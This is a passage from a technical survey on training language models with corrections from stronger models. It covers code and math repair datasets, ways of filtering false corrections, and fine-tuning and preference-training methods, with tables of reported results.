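In *LeDex*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2024) had the corrector explain each bug before fixing it. To collect wrong programs, they sampled 20 solutions from StarCoder and CodeLlama for each problem in three existing datasets that include tests. The corrector, GPT-3.5-Turbo, received the problem, the wrong program, and the error message or failed test. Unlike ChatGPT in the personalised distillation experiments, it did not receive a known solution.

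It fixed 46% of the wrong programs for MBPP, 39% for APPS (a broader set of coding problems) and 26% for CodeContests (competition problems). This produced 13,735 verified fixes from 40,780 wrong programs. As with the math corrections of An and colleagues, nothing checked the explanations.

The students trained on requests for a fix alone, requests for an explanation followed by a fix, and correct first solutions. The table gives recovery rates for requests that asked for an explanation and then a fix, averaged over four tests.

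| Student | Before training | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder-15B | 6.4% | 16.6% | 17.6% |
| CodeLlama-7B | 8.1% | 17.6% | 20.8% |
| CodeLlama-13B | 12.0% | 20.1% | 23.5% |

Most of the gain came from fine-tuning. The later reinforcement learning rewarded fixes for passing tests and for resembling known good fixes. It rewarded explanations for resembling those that had come before good fixes, so the reward did not measure whether an explanation was true.

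After fine-tuning, the students' recovery rates differed by at most 1.1 points depending on whether they were asked to write an explanation before the fix. Every student had trained on both kinds of request, so this comparison doesn't show whether training on explanations helped. Developers found StarCoder's explanations more useful after fine-tuning, rating them 2.6 out of 5, up from 1.7 before training. They rated GPT-3.5-Turbo's 3.2.

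As a further control, Jiang and colleagues trained CodeLlama-7B on correct programs only and compared it with the same model trained on the full data, which also included wrong drafts and their fixes. This comparison separates repair from first answers more clearly than the personalised distillation experiments do.

| Training data | HumanEval, first answer | HumanEval, after one revision | MBPP, first answer | MBPP, after one revision |
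|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right programs only | 40.1% | 43.9% | 46.2% | 49.6% |
| Full data | 37.0% | 53.0% | 48.9% | 58.0% |

The student revised only programs that had failed the scoring tests, so it could not break a correct one. Its HumanEval scores therefore imply that it fixed about 6% of its failed programs when trained without repair data and 25% when trained with it. This suggests that practicing repair taught the student something it had not learned from writing correct programs. With repair data, its first answers got worse on HumanEval and better on MBPP.

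Training on a stronger model's corrections also produced a better student. After one revision, CodeLlama-7B scored 53.0% on HumanEval when trained on data from GPT-3.5-Turbo, 47.3% with data from the larger CodeLlama-34B, and 45.7% with its own data. Without this training, it scored 40.1%. A weaker corrector probably produces fewer valid fixes, so the differences may reflect the amount of data as well as its quality.

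### Feedback as the bottleneck

A student that revises its program gets a second try, which would solve some problems even if it started from scratch. *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson, Inala and colleagues, 2023) therefore compared revising programs with writing more from scratch, allowing the same total number of programs for each method. Tests identified any programs that worked, and no model received extra training.

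Revision often had little or no advantage. On APPS, GPT-4 did 5% better than the baseline, in relative terms, when it wrote ten programs and revised each once, but 3% worse when it wrote two programs and revised each ten times. Starting from many different drafts worked better than revising a few repeatedly, probably because at least one draft was then more likely to be nearly right.

The model's explanation of what had gone wrong seemed to be the weak point. When GPT-3.5 revised its code using GPT-4's explanations, it beat its self-repair and the baseline at every budget. The weaker Code Llama did too when a stronger model supplied the explanations.

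GPT-4's explanations could also be improved. Olausson and colleagues recruited 16 people to write feedback on 40 of GPT-4's failed programs. GPT-4's revisions passed the tests 33.3% of the time with its own feedback and 52.6% of the time with human feedback. On competition problems, human feedback raised the success rate from 3.7% to 14.7%. Of 80 pieces of feedback from each source, 32 of GPT-4's were plainly inaccurate, compared with 7 of the human ones. People also sometimes said they were unsure, which GPT-4 never did. Only two of the human comments contained code or pseudocode, so the improvement did not come from people giving GPT-4 the answer.

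This suggests that a stronger corrector helps largely by diagnosing the bug, which makes the unchecked explanations in the training data more worrying. These numbers are old, however. *ReflexiCoder* (Jiang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train an 8-billion-parameter model to review and revise its own code, with test results as part of the reward and no stronger corrector. The model solved 94.5% of HumanEval in a single attempt and 95.7% when prompted to review its work, compared with GPT-4's 67.0% in 2023. Scores this high leave very little room to measure repair on HumanEval.

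For very small models, even accurate information about an error may not help. *Form, Not Content?* (İşcan, 2026) tested models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters on 40 problems that they had consistently failed. Each method had four attempts per problem. The models wrote a program that passed the public tests for 10 problems when the prompts contained real information about past errors, and for 12 when the prompts kept the same layout but left out the useful content.

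İşcan also trained small add-on modules for the models. With a module trained on real errors, the model solved 8 problems, the same number as without one. With a module trained on errors matched to the wrong tasks, it solved 10. These counts are too small to show that error information is useless, and İşcan does not claim that they do. They do show the value of a placebo such as the mismatched errors, because without one, a gain from a prompt's format can be mistaken for a gain from its content. The other experiments on code repair described here have no placebo.

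### More specific error messages

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Correction Distillation for Structured Data Question Answering*, made the error messages more helpful. Their student, Llama-3.1-8B, writes a series of simple function calls to answer questions about tables and about knowledge graphs, which store facts as links between things. GPT-4 provides the corrections.

Many faulty queries break rules that a program can check. If the student calls a function named "subtract" that doesn't exist, a message points out the error and lists the functions that do exist. Another message warns that a step returned nothing, as when a query looks for someone from Utah under "Hometown" but the data lists Utah under "Colleges".

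Training has two stages. In the first, GPT-4 corrects both the student's mistakes and its own, for up to three rounds, and the student learns from the corrections that reach the right answer. It learns both to write a correct query directly and to diagnose and correct a wrong query given its error message. In the second stage, the student corrects its own queries, and training makes the final correct query more probable and the earlier wrong ones less probable.

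The table gives the student's accuracy when it can revise in response to error messages. WikiSQL and WTQ are sets of questions about tables. The student had not trained on TabFact, a set of statements about tables to be judged true or false.

| Training | WikiSQL | WTQ | TabFact |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.5% | 35.1% | 64.0% |
| Correct queries only | 79.3% | 42.2% | 75.4% |
| Personalised distillation | 84.2% | 44.3% | 79.8% |
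| Self-correction distillation | 86.9% | 48.9% | 83.4% |

Part of the lead over personalised distillation probably comes from broader data, since that baseline left out GPT-4's own mistakes and the queries GPT-4 got right. This doesn't contradict the finding that another model's repairs are a poor substitute for the student's own, because here the student trained on GPT-4's mistakes in addition to its own.

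When Zhu and colleagues replaced specific error messages with a bare notice that an error had occurred, accuracy fell by 3.2 points on WikiSQL and 4.1 on WTQ. Removing error messages had lowered the 6B code student's score after revision by only about 1 point. The tasks and models differ, but a message that lists the permitted functions nearly gives the fix, while a student given a failed unit test still has to find the cause.

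The success rates for different errors support this. The student corrected 45.5% of the queries that broke a rule, slightly more than GPT-4's 40.2%, but only 15.7% of those that failed when run, against GPT-4's 27.6%. The messages can also lead the student to change a correct query, because the right answer is sometimes empty and an empty result triggers a warning.

### Whole repositories

Current coding agents work in software repositories. An agent may search, edit and run code for dozens of turns before it submits a change, so the corrector has no short draft to fix. Researchers have adapted the method in several ways.

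*SWE-growth* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also focuses on failed tasks, but trains the student on a stronger model's own solutions instead of repairs to the student's code. One model inserts bugs into working repositories, and the student, Qwen3-Coder-30B, tries to fix each bug four times. If all four attempts fail and the stronger model succeeds in at least two of its own four, the student trains on the successful attempts. It then trains with reinforcement learning on tasks that it solves some of the time. In a preliminary test, the student failed all four attempts on 47 of 63 tasks, and the stronger model solved 17 of those 47 at least once.

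After three rounds, the student's score on SWE-bench Pro, a test built from software issues, had risen from 27.7% to 31.7%. Ordinary distillation on more than 6,500 tasks reached 30.8%, but scores vary by about a point between evaluation runs, so this gap is too small to separate the two methods. The difference was clearer on TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks that neither student had trained on, where the score rose from 11.0% to 17.2% with the new method but fell to 9.8% with ordinary distillation. The reinforcement learning may account for much of that difference. Liang and colleagues did not have the stronger model repair the student's failed attempts, so their experiment did not repeat the 2023 comparison that favored repairs.

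Giving the stronger model extra information also helps at this scale, as seeing a known solution may have helped ChatGPT. *From Patches to Trajectories* (2026) describes a teacher that uses privileged information to write worked examples of software fixes. The full method added 8.0 points to the student's pass@1. The gain came from hard issues that a teacher without that information would have failed to fix, and that the usual filtering by tests would have discarded.

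The method most similar to personalised distillation corrects the student while it works. Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, adapted it from an older method used in robotics and other sequential tasks. At each turn, a random draw decides whether the student or a stronger model acts. Either way, the stronger model records what it would do in that situation, and the student trains on those recorded actions. The stronger model acts less often as training goes on, so the student increasingly learns from situations its own actions led to.

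On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real GitHub issues, the 4-billion-parameter student scored 27.3% and the 8-billion-parameter student 29.8%. They beat on-policy distillation, the best of the other training methods, by 3.9 and 3.6 points. The method gives up one safeguard of the 2023 algorithm, because tests can check a finished change to the code but not whether a single step along the way, such as opening a particular file, was a good one.

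Li and colleagues also tried a version closer to correcting a draft, in which the student starts the task and the stronger model takes over partway through and finishes it. This worked better than training the student to imitate the stronger model's complete solutions, but only about as well as on-policy distillation. One likely reason is that the student sees the results of its own actions only in the early part of each task, so it gets no practice recovering from the mistakes it would make later.

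## Choosing which corrections to keep

A correction is worth training on if it is right and the student model can learn from it. A correction can be easy to learn but wrong about which step failed, or it can be right but rely on algebra that a small model can't follow. Developers usually test whether a correction is right with an automatic check, such as comparing against a known answer, but many don't test whether the student can learn from it.

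### How false corrections get into the data

Error propagation occurs when a mistake in a draft or correction enters the training data and the student learns it. This happens most simply when a right answer comes with wrong reasoning. In the photo problem, for example, GPT-4 labeled a correct subtraction as the mistake but still reached the right answer, 38.

In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) examined correct answers by a 4-billion-parameter model and sorted the flaws in its reasoning into six types.

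| Flaw | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Skipped precondition | 34 | Dividing by x without checking that x isn't 0, when x turns out to be 2 |
| Numerical coincidence | 22 | Canceling the 6s in 16/64 to get 1/4 |
| Overgeneralization | 21 | Testing n = 1, 2 and 3, then asserting the rule for every n |
| Miracle step | 21 | Several confused steps, then the correct x = 1003 from nowhere |
| Unverified assumption | 18 | Assuming a triangle is equilateral, which happens to be the case that matters |
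| Error with no effect | 15 | Finding x = −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for \|x\| |

These were ordinary solutions, but a corrector's repaired solution can have the same flaws. Stronger models also reach correct answers through flawed reasoning. Mang and colleagues gave leading models of 2025 32 questions that the small model had only ever answered correctly through flawed reasoning. Such reasoning was behind 4 of GPT-5's 29 correct answers and 12 of o4-mini's 25. Rates on ordinary questions are presumably lower.

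Miracle steps seem to come partly from memory. When the small model had to answer without working through the problem, the right answer was among its 64 most likely answers for 83% of the problems where it had written a miracle step, compared with 63% of those where its solution had other flaws. This is a concern for correction data built on public problem sets, because a corrector may have memorized an answer it can't derive.

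A student can learn errors of this kind even as its scores improve. In *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026), distillation on medical questions raised accuracy, but the rate of factual errors found by a judge model also rose, by at least 15.6 percentage points in every kind of reasoning step. A model can still answer a multiple-choice question correctly when it rules out a wrong option for a false reason.

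A correction can also inherit a mistake from the draft. Suppose a draft divides by x without checking that x isn't 0, then makes an arithmetic slip, and the corrector fixes only the slip. If x is 2, the answer is right and the correction passes. The danger is greatest when the student learns to reproduce the draft's opening steps, as in the failure-profiling method of Zhu and colleagues. They read 50 of their training examples to see whether the corrector had found the first error. It had in 44, but it stopped too early in 4 and too late in 2. In those 2, the steps it kept included the mistake, so the student would learn to make it.

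Two in 50 would mean about 2,600 of the 65,760 examples in that dataset, though a sample this small is compatible with rates from 0.5% to 14%. Zhu and colleagues also moved the boundary by one step on 12% of the questions, and the student's average accuracy fell only from 80.0% to 79.7%. But they moved only the point from which they scored the corrections and left the corrector's texts unchanged, so the experiment doesn't show that inherited errors are harmless.

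With code, bugs get through when the tests are too weak. If a program should return the second-largest distinct number in a list, a repair that removes duplicates and then sorts will crash on [5, 5], which has only one distinct number. If none of the five tests contains such a list, the repair goes into the training data. Long, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Evidence Should a Coding Agent's Self-Correction Carry?*, give some idea of how often choosing by a few tests gives a wrong program. For each of 500 tasks, they used four visible tests to choose one of eight programs, then ran hidden tests. On CodeARC, where a model must work out a program from examples of its behavior, the chosen program was right for 27.0% of tasks, while a perfect choice from the same eight would have been right for 31.2%. So when at least one of the eight programs was right, choosing by the visible tests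 gave a wrong one about one time in seven. On RunBugRun, a set of buggy programs, the figures were 71.4% and 75.4%.

In the last route, the corrector sees the known answer before it starts and can invent reasoning that leads to it. To get realistic examples of schoolchildren's errors, Ikram, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Paths to the Same Mistake*, gave Claude Sonnet 4 problems with deliberately wrong answers and asked for reasoning that would produce them. In one problem, Julia buys a package of spoons, gets 5 more from her husband, uses 3 and has 12 left. The package held 10 spoons, but the target answer was 4. The model correctly worked out 10, then subtracted 6 for no good reason. Ikram and colleagues call this "correct-then-fudge". If the target were the right answer, the model would instead be fudging bad reasoning to reach a true conclusion, and a reader would be less likely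 to notice.

In *HEAL*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) looked for such reasoning when the supplied answers were right. They had Qwen3-32B solve competition problems unaided, solve harder ones with the answer supplied, and repair its own failed attempts at the hardest ones, again with the answer. GPT-5.4 then judged 30 solutions of each kind and found serious errors or dependence on the supplied answer in 1 of the unaided solutions, 5 of those written with the answer, and 8 of the repairs. The problems also got harder in that order, so the supplied answer may explain only part of the increase.

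Giving the corrector the correct answer also makes it much less informative to check whether its corrections reach that answer. In the work of Zhu and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3.2 receives the correct answer and writes five candidate corrections per problem. Their Llama student failed at least once on 63,062 problems, and for 62,740 of them (99.5%), at least one candidate had the right answer. DeepSeek-V3.2 may have been able to solve most of these unaided, but a corrector that can copy the answer will pass the check whether or not it has identified the student's mistake.

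### How many false records to expect

The 50-case audit by An and colleagues implied about 1,000 false diagnoses among their 12,523 GSM8K records, but the sampling error is large. The standard error of a share p estimated from n cases is √(p(1 − p)/n), which here is √(0.08 × 0.92/50), or 3.8 percentage points. A 95% interval suited to small counts runs from about 400 to 2,400 false diagnoses. Estimating the share to within 2 points either way would require reading about 700 corrections. At three minutes each, that is roughly a week's work, which seems a small effort for a dataset that other developers may reuse.

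### What each check misses

| Check | Keeps a correction if | False corrections it lets through | Good corrections it discards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer match | The final answer equals the known one | Wrong diagnoses, lucky errors, reasoning invented to fit the answer | Sound repairs when the known answer is wrong |
| Tests | The program passes every test | Bugs on untested inputs, false explanations of the bug | Correct programs when a test is wrong |
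| Judge model | Another model finds the reasoning sound | Errors that the judge can't recognize | Valid but unusual reasoning |
| Agreement | Other correctors or samples take the same steps | Mistakes that most of them share | Valid methods that few of them use |

The checks have different weaknesses, so combining them makes sense. *Learning from Diverse Reasoning Paths with Routing and Collaboration* (2025) first discards every solution with a wrong final answer, then has a judge model look for invented or spurious steps in the rest. Matching answers first saves money, since comparing two numbers costs almost nothing.

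A strong judge may overlook flaws in reasoning that it can easily correct. Ikram and colleagues gave models a pupil's faulty working with the final answer hidden, and told them to continue it without correcting the mistake. Claude Opus 4.6 reached the pupil's wrong answer in 21.6% of cases and the correct answer in 70.4%. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters, trained for the task, reached the pupil's answer in 70.2%. The experiment didn't involve judging, but a model that repairs reasoning even when told not to might also overlook a gap in a correction. The same procedure could be used to check corrections. The small model would finish the working with the final answer hidden, and the correction would be discarded if the model reached a different answer.

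Judges also do better with specific criteria. Mang and colleagues wrote a separate marking scheme for each problem and trained a model to grade the whole solution against it. Using these grades as the reward in reinforcement learning led to 71% fewer miracle steps than rewarding only right answers.

Filtering corrections by agreement requires neither a known answer nor a judge. *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (2026) compares many solutions to the same problem, keeps the steps that many of them share, and drops the rare ones. This works if no particular mistake turns up in most solutions. But models often repeat the same mistake, as the "stubborn" failures in Zhu and colleagues' scheme show. Correctors from different developers would probably share fewer errors than repeated samples from one model.

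Zhang and colleagues use a statistical check aimed at reasoning that jumps to a supplied answer. For each step, they calculate

suspicion = perplexity of the step / (remaining uncertainty about the answer + 0.01).

The remaining uncertainty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives the right answer after reading the step. An ordinary step might have a perplexity of 2 and leave an uncertainty of 1, for a suspicion of about 2. A jump might have a perplexity of 6 and leave an uncertainty of 0.05, for a suspicion of 100. Suspicion is therefore high when a step is hard to predict from what came before but makes the answer almost certain. For each solution, Zhang and colleagues ignore the last two steps, where the answer is normally stated, and take the highest peak among the others. They then discard the 20% of solutions with the highest peaks.

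After this filtering, GPT-5.4 found problems in 2 of 30 solutions written with the answer, down from 5, and in 3 of 30 repairs, down from 8. Of 30 solutions that the filter had discarded, GPT-5.4 judged 17 bad and 13 acceptable. So the filter discards nearly as many acceptable solutions as bad ones, which matters more for hard problems, where good solutions are scarce.

### Weighting corrections by their evidence

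A developer can weight corrections instead of keeping or discarding each one outright. In October 2026, Long and colleagues proposed giving each code correction a weight between 0 and 1, which sets how strongly the model trains on it. The weight depends on the test results and on how much evidence they provide.

Suppose a program should add the numbers from 1 to n but stops at n − 1, and the correction extends the range by one. The computer runs both versions on the same four tests. The correction can make a failing test pass, make a passing test fail, or leave a test passing or failing as before. Here it makes all four failing tests pass.

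Each test then gets a relevance score based on how closely its text resembles that of the code change, and the scores are scaled to add up to 1. The effective number of tests is E = 1/Σp², where p is each test's scaled score. Four equally relevant tests give E = 4, but if one test scores 0.97 and the other three score 0.01 each, E is about 1.06.

To turn this into a weight, the method starts with a count of 0.1 for each of the four outcomes and distributes E among them according to the results. Dividing each count by the total gives the estimated probability of that outcome. The expected benefit u is the probability of a fix minus the probability of a break. The uncertainty σ is the standard deviation of that benefit, which shrinks as E grows. The weight is u − 0.5σ, or 0 if that is negative.

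| | Four equally relevant tests | One dominant test |
|---|---|---|
| Effective number of tests, E | 4 | 1.06 |
| Expected benefit, u | (4.1 − 0.1)/4.4 = 0.909 | (1.16 − 0.1)/1.46 = 0.726 |
| Uncertainty, σ | 0.154 | 0.369 |
| Weight | 0.832 | 0.542 |

The idea is sensible, but E is a crude measure of evidence. Long and colleagues point out that copying every test doubles E, although the copies add no information. Five versions of one easy test would therefore look like strong support for a correction.

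Long and colleagues got mixed results. They trained three models on weighted corrections the models had made to their own programs, then tested each on 500 tasks from each of four sets and compared the results with the same model's before training. DeepSeek-Coder went from 75 solved CodeARC tasks to 102, a gain of 5.4 points and the only clear gain among the twelve results. Gemma 3 had the two clear losses, falling from 36 solved tasks to 2 on one set of coding problems and from 31 to 4 on another. Without a run that gave the same corrections equal weight, there is no way to know whether the weighting caused the gain or limited the losses. The weighting formula uses only test results, so a developer could also apply it to a stronger model's corrections, but Long and colleagues did not try that.

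### How much wrong data hurts

Strict filtering is a waste of effort if students can learn almost as well from bad data as from good data. Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2025) tested this with ordinary worked solutions in *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision*. A smaller model, trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length, wrote solutions to competition problems. A larger student then trained on all of these solutions, only those with right answers, or only those with wrong answers. The table gives average accuracy over five tests.

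| Student and solver | Before training | All solutions | Right answers only | Wrong answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B student, 1.5B solver | 30.7% | 45.6% | 50.8% | 43.8% |
| 14B student, 7B solver | 35.9% | 50.0% | 53.2% | 50.3% |
| 32B student, 14B solver | 38.9% | 58.7% | 59.8% | 55.9% |

Training only on wrong answers still raised accuracy by 13 to 17 points. Students trained only on right answers beat those trained on everything by 1.1 to 5.2 points, even though they had fewer examples. The gap between students trained on right answers and those trained on wrong ones is probably smaller than it looks, because one of the five tests, AMC, has just 40 questions but counts for a fifth of the average. Without AMC, the gap shrinks from 7.0 points to 3.7 for the 7B student and from 3.9 to 1.1 for the 32B student.

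The students seem to have learned mainly to reason at length. The 7B student scored 71.2% on MATH problems when the solver was the 1.5B model trained to reason at length, but 67.2% when the solver was a 32B model without that training. A long solution that ends in a wrong answer can still be a good example of how to set out a problem and work through it, and most of its steps may be correct.

This is a poor guide to the effect of false diagnoses. A record that marks a correct step as wrong gives the student a bad example of the skill it is supposed to learn. Yuan and colleagues scored only the student's final answers, where the harm might not appear. A student could solve as many problems as before but become more likely to find fault with correct work. To measure this, a developer could keep the drafts and repaired solutions fixed, replace a known share of the diagnoses with false ones,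 and count how often the student marks a correct step as wrong.

Existing evidence on bad corrections is indirect. Wang, Yue and Chen got large gains from GPT-4o's comments, although about 20% of them contained inaccuracies. But Zhang and colleagues found that leaving out their suspicion filter lowered a 14B student's accuracy from 54.0% to 42.1% on AIME 2024, and by 1.6 to 4.2 points on four other tests. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the smaller losses on the other tests are more reliable evidence. They suggest that reasoning invented to fit an answer harms the student even when the answer is right.

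### Corrections within the student's reach

A correct correction may still be poor training data for a particular student. *Selective Reflection-Tuning* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to use the student's own probabilities to choose which corrections to keep. Its data were general instructions, such as requests for advice or short texts, and responses to them. A stronger model rewrote each instruction and then each response, and a score calculated from the student's probabilities determined whether to accept the new version.

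For instructions, the score is the student's perplexity on the response given the instruction, divided by its perplexity on the response alone. If the instruction lowers the perplexity from 12 to 6, the score is 0.5. A higher score means the instruction helps the student less in predicting the response. Li and colleagues take this as a sign of difficulty and keep the version with the higher score. For responses, they reverse the calculation to measure how much the response helps the student predict the instruction, and keep the version that helps more. They want challenging instructions with responses that are clearly connected to them.

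GPT-4 compared the resulting 7B model's responses with those of other models on 218 instructions. Against a model trained on every rewrite, it won 68 times, lost 53 and tied 97, a difference that could easily be chance. Against a model trained on a random choice between old and new versions, it won 81 times and lost 43, which is a much clearer difference. Judgments of general chat responses are weak evidence about mathematics, but the work established that the student's probabilities could be useful for selection.

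Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, showed how much the right training data depends on the student's size. They trained ten students on solutions to the same 7,500 MATH problems, comparing long solutions containing a lot of reflection with short ones, and solutions from a 72B model with those from a 3B model. The table gives the change in average accuracy over five tests for the Qwen2.5 students.

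| Student | Long instead of short solutions | 72B instead of 3B author |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | −4.7 | −3.5 |
| 1.5B | −7.1 | −0.8 |
| 3B | −3.1 | +0.3 |
| 7B | +1.7 | +6.6 |
| 14B | +4.9 | +3.0 |
| 32B | +13.7 | +6.5 |

Li and colleagues call this the "small model learnability gap". The four Llama students followed much the same pattern. Long solutions were worse for every student up to 3B, while solutions from the stronger model were worse only for those up to 1.5B. The effect of size may partly reflect knowledge, since a 1.5B model specialized in mathematics had a smaller gap than a general one.

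A 3B student scored 45.9% when trained on a mix of one part long solutions to four parts short, compared with 43.4% on short solutions alone and 40.3% on long ones alone. This suggests that corrections for a very small student should be brief, perhaps with a few longer ones mixed in. Brief corrections can harm a student that already reasons at length, as when GPT-4o's brief comments lowered a reasoning model's accuracy.

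Failure profiling, published by Zhu and colleagues in November 2026, combines the two ideas. It first adapts the correction to the student's type of failure (stubborn, inconsistent or sporadic, as described earlier), then uses the student's probabilities to choose among several candidates. The method samples only five answers per problem, so a single answer can change which type of failure is assigned.

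The corrector writes five candidate corrections suited to the type of failure. The program discards those with wrong answers, then chooses the one that the student would be most likely to write itself. It measures this by averaging the student's log-probability per token over only the first eight sentences after the point where the draft went wrong.

Zhu and colleagues use such a short window because the correction is hardest for the student to predict there. Across 200 examples, the average log-probability was about −0.85, equivalent to a 43% chance per token. It fell to about −3.5, or 3%, where the correction departs from the draft, and recovered within roughly 25 tokens. After seeing the start of the correction, the student can predict most of the rest, so an average over the whole correction would obscure the drop.

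To see how much the selection contributes, they trained students on the same problems with one text per problem. The table gives average accuracy on five sets of math problems.

| Training text | Llama-3.1-8B | DeepSeek-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| The corrector's own solution | 75.9% | 78.1% |
| A random correction with the right answer | 76.6% | 79.0% |
| The correction the student is likeliest to write | 79.0% | 80.0% |

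Selection added 2.4 points for Llama and 1.0 for DeepSeek. Repeated training runs of the full method varied by 0.3 to 0.4 points, so both gains are probably real. Scoring the whole correction instead of the first eight sentences gave the Llama student 77.3%, only slightly better than random choice.

The wording of the request mattered even more. When every request asked the corrector for the smallest possible fix, the Llama student's average fell to 72.9%, 3 points below training on the corrector's own solutions, so a badly matched correction can be worse than none. However, this uniform instruction was close to the one for sporadic failures. Asking for a complete, structured solution every time might have done much better, and without that comparison it is hard to say how much sorting the failures contributes.

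It is also unclear what the score measures. In the examples that Zhu and colleagues print, the first eight sentences are mostly preliminaries, such as announcing an equation-based framework and listing the given quantities. A low probability for these sentences may mean only that the corrector writes differently from the student. Choosing the most likely candidate would then favor a familiar style, which may be useful in itself, rather than reasoning that the student can follow.

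With the full dataset of 88,900 examples, the method averaged 79.7% for Llama and 80.6% for DeepSeek. LEMMA, an earlier method that generates typical mistakes and pairs them with corrections, averaged 77.3% and 78.8%. But LEMMA scored higher on MATH, the hardest of the five sets, by 2.6 points for Llama and 1.8 for DeepSeek. Zhu and colleagues suggest that LEMMA's mistakes may suit MATH better, or that the answer check may remove too many candidates on hard problems. The check eliminated only 0.5% of the Llama student's problems, though it may have left fewer candidates for others. The preference for familiar steps doesn't seem to be the cause, since random selection did worse on MATH for both students.

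Neither stage of selection evaluates the diagnosis, the short statement of what went wrong. The answer check covers only the final result, and the score excludes the diagnosis. In 90% of the examples, the diagnosis is the first thing the student learns to write.

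## Training the student on corrections

The simplest way to train a student on corrections is to collect them once and have the student learn to copy them. Other methods keep sampling new attempts from the student, so that training addresses mistakes it still makes. These methods take more compute, and some make training unstable.

### Copying the correction

Let x be the question, d the draft and y the correction. In supervised fine-tuning, the student reads x and d and learns to write y by minimizing

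loss = −Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, d, y₁…yₜ₋₁),

where π is the probability that the student gives to each token of the correction after reading everything before it. A token with a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, while one with a probability of 0.05 adds 3.0.

Masking leaves the draft's tokens out of the training loss, so the student reads its mistake but does not learn to repeat it. This is easy when the draft and the correction are separate texts, but harder when a single solution includes a mistake, its correction and the steps that follow.

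Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested whether solutions of that kind teach a model to make mistakes. They trained language models from scratch on computer-generated word problems in which each step calculates one quantity from others. A program inserted wrong steps at a chosen rate. Each wrong step starts on a quantity that the model can't calculate yet, and is immediately followed by a marker meaning "go back". Because the program inserted the errors, the experiment doesn't depend on a corrector's judgment to identify them.

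On the hardest problems in one test set, a model trained on error-free solutions got 78% right, while one trained on solutions with errors in roughly half the steps got 94%. The second model also trained on fewer problems, because both had the same training budget and the errors used up part of it. Masking the errors hardly changed average accuracy over all the tests, which was 97.7% with masking and 97.5% without.

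The models also rarely wrote mistakes. When 20% of steps had an inserted error, the trained model went back fewer than 0.3 times per problem on average, because the right step was still the most likely one at each point. When 50% of steps had an error, without masking, it went back two to four times. These results apply to mistakes that the text immediately retracts. A false diagnosis, such as GPT-4's in the photo problem, is never retracted, so the student learns it as if it were true.

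### Small updates and full updates

Many developers save memory by training with low-rank updates. They freeze the student's weights and, for each large weight matrix, train two thin matrices whose product is added to it. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-8 update has 65,536 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million.

Ye and colleagues tried to teach correction to models previously trained only on error-free solutions, using data with errors in 20% of steps. Before this additional training, the models averaged 91.8%.

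| Training on solutions with corrections | Errors not masked | Errors masked |
|---|---|---|
| Low-rank updates, smallest size | 85.2% | 90.5% |
| Low-rank updates, best size | 92.1% | 92.9% |
| Updating all weights | 96.9% | 96.9% |
| Including corrections from the start | 96.2% | 96.3% |

Low-rank updates improved results by about a point at best, and small ones made results worse, especially without masking. Updating all the weights worked, but it required as much additional training as the model had already received. Ye and colleagues suggest that a model has to change its internal computations to find another way forward after a mistake, which a small update may not be able to achieve.

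Detecting a mistake took far less training, but a model can carry information about its error and still be unable to correct it. A detector trained with a rank-8 update to one layer could determine from a model's internal state, with 99% accuracy, whether the model was able to work out a given quantity next. Its accuracy was only about 60% on the steps where the model had gone wrong. Having the model back up and try again whenever the detector found an error raised accuracy on the hardest problems from 78% to 80%, compared with 95% for a model trained on corrections from the start.

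An and colleagues got better results with low-rank updates, which they used for their main comparisons. With their expanded question set, however, much of Llama-2-70B's gain on MATH depended on updating all the weights. Their success with low-rank updates is compatible with the earlier result, because they scored only first answers, and their students did not have to notice and correct a mistake. Low-rank updates may be enough to improve first answers with a modest set of corrections, but too small to teach a new habit of revising. The evidence that they are too small to teach revising comes from artificial problems with one type of error.

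Ye and colleagues also generated mistakes without a corrector. They took a later step from a correct solution, inserted it too early and followed it with a retraction. Inserting these fake errors at a 10% rate raised average accuracy to 95.5%, but a 50% rate lowered it to 74.6%, even though real errors at that rate gave the best results of all. Some of the fake errors were valid steps, since certain steps can come in either order, so at a high rate the model may have learned to retract correct work.

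### Preferring the corrector's diagnosis

A student that only copies corrections never sees an example of a bad one. Preference training gives it pairs of texts and makes one more probable relative to the other. The usual method is direct preference optimization (DPO), which minimizes

loss = −log σ(β[log(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻))]).

Here y⁺ is the preferred text, y⁻ is the rejected one, π₀ is a frozen copy of the student from before this stage, σ is a function that maps any number to one between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the student can move from the copy. At the start, the student and the copy assign the same probabilities, so the bracket is 0 and the loss is 0.69. The loss falls as y⁺ becomes more probable relative to y⁻. This can happen even when both become less probable, as long as the probability of y⁻ falls by a larger factor.

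*SuperCorrect* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used this method after supervised fine-tuning. For the fine-tuning, OpenAI's o1-mini and GPT-4o mini rewrote solutions to 100,000 math problems as "thought templates". A template puts each step in its own labeled block, adds an explanation to the tricky steps, and ends with a general method for similar problems.

The fine-tuned students then attempted more problems, and a corrector looked for the first wrong step in each failed solution. Each preference pair begins with the question and the correct steps before that point. The preferred text is the corrector's explanation and repair, which it wrote with access to the reference solution. The rejected text is the explanation and repair that the student wrote without that access. Another model compared the corrector's work with the reference solution and sent it back up to three times if it found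 a fault. On MATH, this check raised the share of GPT-4o mini's texts that were correct from 92.4% to 98.8%.

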